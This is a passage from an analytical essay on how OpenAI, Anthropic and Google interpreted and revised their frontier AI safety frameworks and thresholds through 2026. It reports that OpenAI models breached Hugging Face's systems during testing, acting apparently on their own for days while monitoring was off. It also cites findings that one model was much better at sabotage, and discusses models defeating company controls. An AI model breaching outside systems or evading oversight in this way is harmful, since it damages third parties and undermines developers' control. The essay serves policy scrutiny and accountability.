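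Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company writes its own plan and may change it when necessary, and the law requires only that it follow the plan and be honest about it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

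OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", and that the Midas Project had misread the clause. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process. OpenAI also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. In these replies, OpenAI did not argue that SB 53 did not cover its Preparedness Framework.

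### Which reading fits the framework better?

The wording of the clause supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI attached one condition to the safeguard, "large-scale internal deployment", so it evidently knew how to limit the rule. It treated the phrase "in conjunction with" as a second condition, although that phrase comes from the description of a risk.

OpenAI's best argument comes from the layout of the table. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader can fairly ask which risk each safeguard addresses. Cybersecurity is the only High threshold that requires misalignment safeguards and the only one whose risk description includes long-range autonomy, so the requirement is almost certainly connected to that autonomy. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying the plausible ways a given deployment could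 cause severe harm. If a model cannot act alone for long, the danger these safeguards address may not be plausible.

But OpenAI's reading fits badly with Appendix C.2, which the clause refers to. The appendix lists five arguments that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is a set of long-range autonomy tests. So OpenAI must make its case even for a model that cannot act alone, and it can do so by testing the model and showing that it lacks the ability. If the clause applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the argument that a model lacks autonomous capability would have almost no use.

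A separate table is also a problem for OpenAI's reading, though a smaller one than the appendix. The table covers abilities that OpenAI was still studying, including long-range autonomy, and calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model with one of these abilities also rates High in any category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity clause mostly repeats this. OpenAI could answer that the table lists only "potential" responses, and that company policies often repeat themselves.

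The two readings lead to different results mainly when nobody can measure autonomy well.

| Evidence on long-range autonomy | The clause as written | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests show that the model has it | OpenAI must have misalignment safeguards | Same |
| Good tests rule it out | OpenAI must make a safety case, and the tests can supply it | OpenAI need not do anything further under the clause |
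| No good test exists | OpenAI must make its case with other evidence | OpenAI need not do anything further if its experts think the model lacks autonomy |

GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests or defined threshold for long-range autonomy and had to rely on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks.

The other evidence was mixed. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI took these tests to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. However, it solved none of the challenges in a more realistic test by the security firm Irregular, which required it to plan and carry out multi-stage attacks.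 OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding, and the company may well have been right that the model fell short of it.

OpenAI treated its two doubts about the model differently. It could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution. It was also uncertain about the model's autonomy, but there it took the lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model was rarely deceptive but much better at sabotage than earlier models. It noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's reading of the clause relied on an argument of this kind.

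The clause protects OpenAI against a model that could defeat the company's own controls, which a model that needs constant human direction is unlikely to do. That purpose does not fully settle the question, because OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it regards any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. It would be odd to accept that tests tend to miss abilities and then remove a safeguard because tests had not found a particular ability.

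On balance, the stricter reading is better. OpenAI's reading is arguable and has a basis in the April 2025 text, so the company did not simply invent it when the rule became inconvenient. But this reading adds a condition to the clause and makes part of the appendix nearly pointless.

Even on the stricter reading, OpenAI did not necessarily break its framework. The appendix lets the company rely on any of the five arguments, and OpenAI had some evidence that the model was well behaved. It could have put that evidence in a misalignment Safeguards Report and asked the Safety Advisory Group whether it was enough. The system card summarizes a Safeguards Report on misuse but does not describe one on misalignment.

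### How long was the reading hidden?

The episode only partly resembles secret surveillance law. OpenAI disclosed its reading of the rule on the day it released the model, and the Midas Project objected within the week. By contrast, the FISC approved bulk collection of phone records for seven years before any of its judges wrote out the reasoning.

However, the clause is about internal use, which began before the release. By February 5, OpenAI had monitoring data on how GPT-5.3-Codex behaved when its own staff used it. If that use was large-scale, the company relied on the narrower reading for some time while nobody outside could see it. It is also unclear when OpenAI noticed the problem, since "recently realized" could mean days or months.

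OpenAI disclosed its reading in a system card but left the framework unchanged. Someone who reads only the framework would still expect the safeguards to apply to every model rated High in cybersecurity that OpenAI's staff use on a large scale. OpenAI could instead have published a new version of the framework, with the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" added to the clause. Critics would probably have called this a retreat, but they could not have accused OpenAI of ignoring its own rule.

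### A different document for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI designated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, as its framework under California's SB 53. The new framework's chapter on assessing and mitigating risk repeats the High and Critical definitions for cybersecurity almost word for word, under the names Tier 2 and Tier 3. But the chapter omits the clause on misalignment safeguards and the pledge to halt development at the Critical level. It includes a more general commitment that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and will document why it considers the risks acceptable.

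Anyone repeating the Midas Project's complaint about a newer model would therefore also have to argue that the clause still has legal force. OpenAI wrote that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", which may help a critic, but it gave only the new one as its framework under the law. The more specific promises are now in the older one, which has the weaker claim to legal force. The move does not show that OpenAI was trying to escape the clause, since Anthropic also keeps legal compliance in separate documents.

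### Had OpenAI's models already reached "Critical"?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had breached Hugging Face's systems during testing. Outside experts thought this showed that OpenAI had reached its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, at which it has pledged to halt development. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Calvin, who thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the criteria. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

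One way for a model to reach the threshold is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston acknowledged that this wording left room for dispute, because the flaws used in the breach may not have included the most severe kind. One breach also does not prove an ability to attack many systems. The alternative test, a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, has no requirement about severity or number. It seems closer to what happened, since the models reportedly worked on their own for days. Deciding whether the strategy was "novel" and the targets "hardened" still requires evidence that OpenAI had and the experts mostly lacked.

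OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers. On August 7 OpenAI wrote that it had assessed its previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High rather than Critical. It did not mention the unreleased model by name. On September 1 OpenAI described Astra, a later model, as the first it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the unreleased model that rating. OpenAI did not explain in either announcement why the breach fell short of the threshold.

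The breach also revived the February argument. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston replied in July that the model behind the breach "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI's own reading of the rule does not obviously exempt that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity and it had apparently acted alone for days.

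OpenAI might still argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", in which case neither reading of the clause would have covered the run that went wrong. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring was not running because the company had underestimated the model. OpenAI said it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It later concluded that the safeguards it already applied to its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, it was not using those safeguards on its own tests.

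### Astra and the pauses

OpenAI's finding about Astra was separate. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer. Immediately after the breach, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused training for two weeks and delayed its largest training run because of both the breach and the early evidence about Astra. Much of the Astra work that did not meet the new security rules was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when it announced the Critical determination.

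These steps took substantial resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as what it was monitoring. But the steps did not amount to a halt in development. OpenAI had written in the framework, separately from its halt pledge, that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development. The August measures fit that passage well. They also suggest that OpenAI can act on a forecast, so its wait for evidence of autonomy in February looks more like a choice than a necessity.

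### The promised rewrite

In the same passage, written in April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level while the 2025 version was still in force.

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment, and that it intended to involve external organizations. Most of the framework dated from 2023, according to Axios. It was not entirely clear who would rewrite it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

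OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18, describes how the company currently contains models during research, tests and monitors them in internal use, and protects them against misuse after release. It does not replace the framework, so both disputed clauses still have their April 2025 wording. The misalignment clause does not mention autonomy, ten months after OpenAI promised to clarify it, and the halt pledge still depends on whether OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards.

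OpenAI has kept using its February reading. It wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the framework required safeguards for internal deployment given Astra's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". OpenAI did not need to mention autonomy, because the framework requires safeguards for any Critical model even during development, whether or not the model can act autonomously. The extra condition made no difference for Astra, because the model met it and OpenAI applied the safeguards. It could matter for a future model that OpenAI rates High but whose autonomy it cannot measure.

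### What outsiders cannot check

The public does not know whether California has investigated. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI safety, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the state found a violation, the penalties could reach millions of dollars.

Only OpenAI's internal records could settle the remaining questions about GPT-5.3-Codex. Drafts from early 2025 might show whether the authors meant the clause to depend on autonomy. The February note was a reinterpretation if staff had planned misalignment safeguards for every model rated High in cybersecurity and dropped the plan when GPT-5.3-Codex passed the tests, but a late correction of bad drafting if they had always assumed the narrower rule. The records might also show how many employees were using the model before the release, and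 what results on the proxy tests would have changed the experts' minds.

Similar questions remain about the unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach, including whether OpenAI reconsidered the model's rating after the breach or kept an earlier one. Some of the answers are probably written down, because OpenAI committed in the framework to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards.

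## How has Anthropic interpreted and rewritten its thresholds?

OpenAI left its disputed clauses unchanged and explained its reading of one in a system card. Anthropic more often changes the text. It has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023 and lists every revision in a dated public log. The log includes interpretations only when Anthropic chose to mention them, so following the full history also requires its model reports, METR's reviews and a document it filed to sell shares.

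| Date | What Anthropic did | Kind of act | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2024 | Replaced test tasks named in the policy | Interpretation | Afterwards, in its October 2024 review |
| May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard | Amendment | From its effective date |
| February 2026 | Found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold | Application that relied on an interpretation | The finding in February, the survey wording behind it in May |
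| February 2026 | Replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 | Amendment | From its effective date |
| April and July 2026 | Settled what the research threshold meant | Amendments that ruled out some readings | From their effective dates |
| August 2026 | Reported that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress | Application | The finding in August, Anthropic's doubts about it in November |
| November 2026 | Determined that it had met the research threshold | Application | Probably within about a week |

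The research threshold concerns AI that automates AI research or greatly speeds it up. Anthropic treats this as a danger in itself because faster progress could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

### What the first review admitted

Besides the late round of tests and the replaced test tasks, Anthropic's October 2024 review listed two shortfalls that made the results less reliable. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Without these techniques, a test can understate what a determined user could get the model to do. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for, so Anthropic relied on observation and "rough predictions".

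Anthropic dealt with one of these four problems by changing its conduct, and began tracking the gaps in its testing. It dealt with the other three by changing the policy, each time for a decent reason. Nobody could measure the buffer reliably, rushed tests were worse, and Anthropic thought the replacement tasks were a stronger check than the originals. But in replacing the tasks, it had read an unclear rule in its own favor before anyone outside the company knew there was a question. Anthropic said it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities" in future.

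The version Anthropic published that month also turned a threshold into a "checkpoint". Previously, a model able to copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Under the new text, this ability would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. Both changes loosened the policy, but neither was a secret reading, because anyone could see them in the log.

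### Insiders and the ASL-3 standard

Until 2026, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 Security Standard was meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without Anthropic's filters.

The ASL-3 security standard had always excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. On May 22, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

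Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains the company's explanation that the biological danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they would more likely get through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the filters on almost any request) than through theft. In the company's view, only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing a model. For automated research, the main worry was that the AI itself would sabotage the company's work, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

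Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected at the time that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. He noted that "sophisticated" insiders included any employee with access to systems that process the weights, which might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminals who hacked one of those employees would gain the same access, so he doubted that Anthropic could exclude the threat from such insiders and still be well protected against outside attackers.

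Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is plausible on probability but weaker on consequences, because the company can fix a jailbreak once it learns of one, whereas it can't recall weights that a thief has posted online. The argument also doesn't explain the timing of the revision. Anthropic called the revision minor and did not say in its log whether it would have met the old wording.

Even so, Greenblatt could make his case only because Anthropic had changed the text. The company could have kept the old footnote and privately decided that "highly sophisticated" included anyone with access to the weights. Its security would have been the same, and outsiders would have kept believing that the standard covered most insiders.

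### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up the rate at which AI systems scale. If a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them.

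On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how the company decided. Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

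Eleven of the 16 participants chose "Unlikely", the lowest available answer, defined as a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic messaged the other five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one, and expected the company to correct its report.

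Setting the survey's dividing line at 50 percent was an interpretation of the policy as well as a choice about survey design. If all 16 employees had privately put the chance of the model crossing the threshold at 40 percent, they would all have ticked "Unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement that the model fell short. Yet the policy then in force required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, and few people would call a 40 percent chance far. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent". It also thought the survey's title and wording might nudge employees toward ruling the threshold out, for instance by asking about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

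METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. The determination was therefore probably right, although the published evidence for it was poor. METR had the survey questions only because Anthropic had supplied them privately. Anthropic could have vetoed the review at that stage but did not, and it removed nothing from the text.

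Whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold made little practical difference. When Anthropic launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its determination, and the report covered much of the same ground as the affirmative case Anthropic would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold.

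### The rewrite of February 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 kept that standard only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and cited an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

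Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzes AI companies' safety documents in detail, thought the change broke promises. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Karnofsky defended the change by saying that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. He is correct about the text, but this doesn't fully answer the complaint about reliance, since Anthropic had presented the commitments as a reason to trust the company.

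Before the February 2026 rewrite, a determination that Anthropic had crossed a threshold could have obliged the company to stop training a model until its safeguards were ready. Such a determination now mostly affects what Anthropic must plan and report.

Anthropic also changed the research threshold. The current policy has no threshold for automating entry-level work, an ability Anthropic had found increasingly hard to rule out. Anthropic now considers the research threshold met if its models could replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably has to do with automated research. Anthropic concedes that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds, or ones that are easier to measure.

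### From 9-fold to 81-fold

In version 3.0, Anthropic described dramatic acceleration as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which models improve or the amount each researcher gets done. In version 3.1, which took effect on April 2, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of model improvement.

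The policy now includes an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms. The two gains multiply, so its effective scale grows 9-fold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold (2 × 9).

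Doubling researchers' productivity achieves much less, because researchers mainly improve algorithms and do not by themselves make chips arrive faster. The table extends Anthropic's example, and its last column shows each year's progress as a multiple of a normal year's.

| Case | Growth in computing power | Gain in efficiency | Effective growth | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
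| Productivity doubles and algorithms improve 40 percent faster | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Productivity doubles and algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Threshold, with computing power growing as usual | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

Even if all the extra productivity turned into better algorithms, the pace would rise by only half. The second row is more realistic, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for experiments to run, though the 40 percent figure is invented. To reach the threshold without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as normal, because a 27-fold gain takes three ordinary years of 3-fold gains. A company could also reach 81-fold by buying 27 times as much computing power, but Anthropic wouldn't count that, because automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

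The choice of reading therefore mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had, on average, from 2021 to 2025. The amount of code shipped is a crude measure of productivity, but a critic who held the other reading could have used that figure to argue that Anthropic had passed the threshold long ago.

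Anthropic described the April change in two slightly different ways. On its website, it wrote that neither edit would "significantly change the substance of the policy". In the policy's change log, it called the edits mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold, to better reflect what it had intended. The second description seems more accurate. Anthropic chose the one of two possible readings that would be met later. That is also the better reading of the original wording, because "two years of progress in one" describes progress rather than effort.

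### The July clarification

Anthropic revised the threshold again in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. The revision concerned cases where overall progress stays constant or slows, but would have been far slower without AI. For example, a shortage of computing power might cut progress to half its normal pace if AI tools didn't make up the difference. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but nobody looking at new models would notice an acceleration.

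Anthropic decided that this would not count, reasoning that the threshold was meant to catch the beginning of runaway self-improvement, in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue unchanged. That reasoning is sensible for the danger Anthropic had in mind, but it doesn't address a company that depends on AI for half its progress and whose staff may no longer follow all of the work.

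The pace must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. This replaces the fixed baseline period of 2018 to 2024. For example, progress might run at a pace of 1 until 2024, rise to 1.5 in 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI, and reach 2.4 in 2026 because of AI. The 2026 pace would be 2.4 times the old baseline, enough to pass the threshold, but only 1.6 times the 2025 pace, which is not enough. Which comparison applies depends on how much AI contributed in 2025, and Anthropic makes that judgment.

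Both revisions made the threshold harder to meet than it would have been under the broadest reading of version 3.0. Each time, Anthropic published the new wording and the question that had prompted it. The policy requires Anthropic to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. This gives outsiders no time to object in advance, but they can compare the texts. Anthropic admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

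### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic soon had to apply the July wording in its *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covered the company's models as of July 15, one week after version 3.4 took effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling.

Anthropic sounded less sure in a private version that it showed to METR. It put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one figure in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's own example, that would mean roughly 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, a difference that no existing measurement of AI progress could reliably detect.

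In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that the evaluators thought the public report understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

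This episode comes closer to secret law than Anthropic's amendments do, but it still falls short because Anthropic had published what the threshold meant. It withheld how close it thought it was to that threshold, which is a fact about one case. Still, a reader of the August report would have been more confident than Anthropic's own staff, and could not have corrected that impression for nearly three months.

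Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company assessed the risk from automated research as low, partly because the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". This is reassuring only if the trend itself is safe. In August, Anthropic had been fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but it also called its models "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going. If Anthropic judges each new model against a trend that is already accelerating, it can approach the threshold without any one model standing out.

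### The November determination

On October 26 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which required it to describe its risks to investors. It warned in the original filing that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR published its main findings three days later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared the findings with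 Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

The text supports Cotra's reading well, but two points leave room for doubt. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, on which AI tends to do best, whereas the policy refers to "aggregate capabilities". And the range from 1.3 to 3 includes many values below 2. The policy also makes the threshold depend on whether "we determine" that one of its conditions holds, so formally only Anthropic can find that it has crossed the threshold.

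On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote in the system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had tested an early version in September and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it too was somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that Anthropic's conclusion on acceleration did not fit what METR had reported days earlier. Mowshowitz thinks such determinations ultimately come down to "vibes", and that these usually lead Anthropic to good decisions but did not in this case.

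The next day Anthropic submitted its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In a passage that Zinner quotes, the company told investors that it now considered the threshold met. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on the observed performance of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

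The two documents reach different conclusions because they cover different subjects. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one model. In the filing, it assessed the pace of its research as a whole, and the policy allows it to count a doubling that it will "observe or expect". Relying on expectation is also cautious, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. This is the clearest example in this history of Anthropic choosing the more restrictive reading.

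The disclosure was less impressive. Zinner checked Anthropic's newsroom and policy page two days later and found no separate announcement, so someone who followed only the company's safety pages would have missed the most important determination it had made under the policy. The news may have appeared first in the share offering because companies are legally liable for misleading statements there. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

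Outsiders cannot check the forecast either. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing such details might speed up the race the threshold is about. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and indicate what kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

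### What the threshold now requires

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy lists company plans in a column beside the threshold, including ambitious security research, keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems, and systematic tests of Claude's behavior. But according to a footnote, this column summarizes commitments made elsewhere and should not be read as "indicating any separate or additional plans". Some of the work had already begun, and Anthropic had launched the security projects by April.

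The recommendations for the whole industry are far more demanding. A developer at this level should be able to make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive. The people Anthropic excluded from its security standard in 2025 are therefore included again, but only as a recommendation.

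A few firm duties depend on the threshold, including an outside review of some Risk Reports and a promise to delay development if Anthropic is clearly in the lead. These apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as any model it concludes "crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". The November determination exposed a gap in that definition, because if Anthropic has met the threshold through its pace and its expectations but its newest model has not, it is unclear whether any existing model is highly capable.

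On one reading, the duties began in November, because the policy's threshold is "intended to reflect" the definition of highly capable models. On another reading, they begin only when Anthropic names a model that crosses the threshold. The promise to delay is a partial exception, since it also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. In it, Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and, as relevant, whether it is meeting the safeguards it recommends for companies that have done so.

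## What counts as releasing or deploying a model?

Many of the AI companies' promises take effect only when a company releases or deploys a "frontier" model. A company can postpone or avoid a duty by reading one of those words narrowly, even if the capability thresholds are clear. Three disputes in 2025 depended on such readings. All three concerned the duty to publish a new model's safety report, which OpenAI calls a system card and Google calls a model card.

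In the ordinary sense of the words, a company releases a model by letting people outside the company use it. It deploys a model by putting it to work, which can also happen inside the company. A frontier model is one of the most advanced of its time.

### What the companies had promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other companies made promises to the Biden administration, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", including the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A model was within scope if it was "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

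At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same companies agreed to assess a frontier model's risks "before deploying" it, to be publicly transparent about how they did so, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) does not define "deploying", just as the 2023 text does not define "public releases". Under the Seoul text, companies had until the next summit, in France, to publish a safety framework, but neither text sets a deadline for reporting on an individual model.

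### An "experimental" model with hundreds of millions of users

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2 a spokesperson said a card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the release was "experimental". According to TIME's later summary, she explained that Google made such releases in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish the card when the model went into production. But a few days before she spoke to TechCrunch, Google had rolled the model out to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

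The card appeared on April 16, 22 days after the release. By then Google was calling the model a "preview". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow only after the company had made the 2.5 series "generally available", and that it would publish one such report per model family. Google therefore had three labels for a model that the public could already use, and it decided when to move from one to the next. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported a further concern from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, that with one report per family, versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity might never get their own, although they can behave quite differently from the original.

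Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The "experimental" label is a poor defense under the 2023 promise, because a model that anyone can use for free has been publicly released. A better defense is that the promise set no deadline. Google did publish a report, as promised, though three weeks later than most people expected.

The label matters more for the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment. Google told TIME that it had tested the model before release but had given it to the UK's AI Security Institute only afterwards. The institute therefore played no part in the assessment before deployment if Google deployed the model on March 25, but it could have taken part if deployment means general availability, which came in June. Either way, Google had agreed to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the Seoul text gives a special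 role to a company's home government, which for Google is the United States.

On August 29, about 60 British parliamentarians protested to the head of Google DeepMind in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), organized by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. They asked Google to adopt the plain definition that "when a model is publicly accessible, it is deployed". In a background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI accused Google of breaking the spirit of its promise on testing. It also accused Google of explicitly breaking its promise to explain whether governments were involved, because the company had not answered reporters who asked. The second charge is stronger because it doesn't depend on what "deploying" means. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports Google's reply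 that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". Google also named several of its outside testers to TIME, five months after the release.

Google did not publish its reading when it released the model. An executive explained it to a reporter nine days later, after people had asked about the missing model card. This was therefore a brief and partial case of a hidden reading, and it stretched words whose meaning was fairly plain.

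### A public release for $200 a month

OpenAI had made its own distinction seven weeks earlier, based on which customers had access. On February 2, 2025, it launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The tool ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, and launched without a system card.

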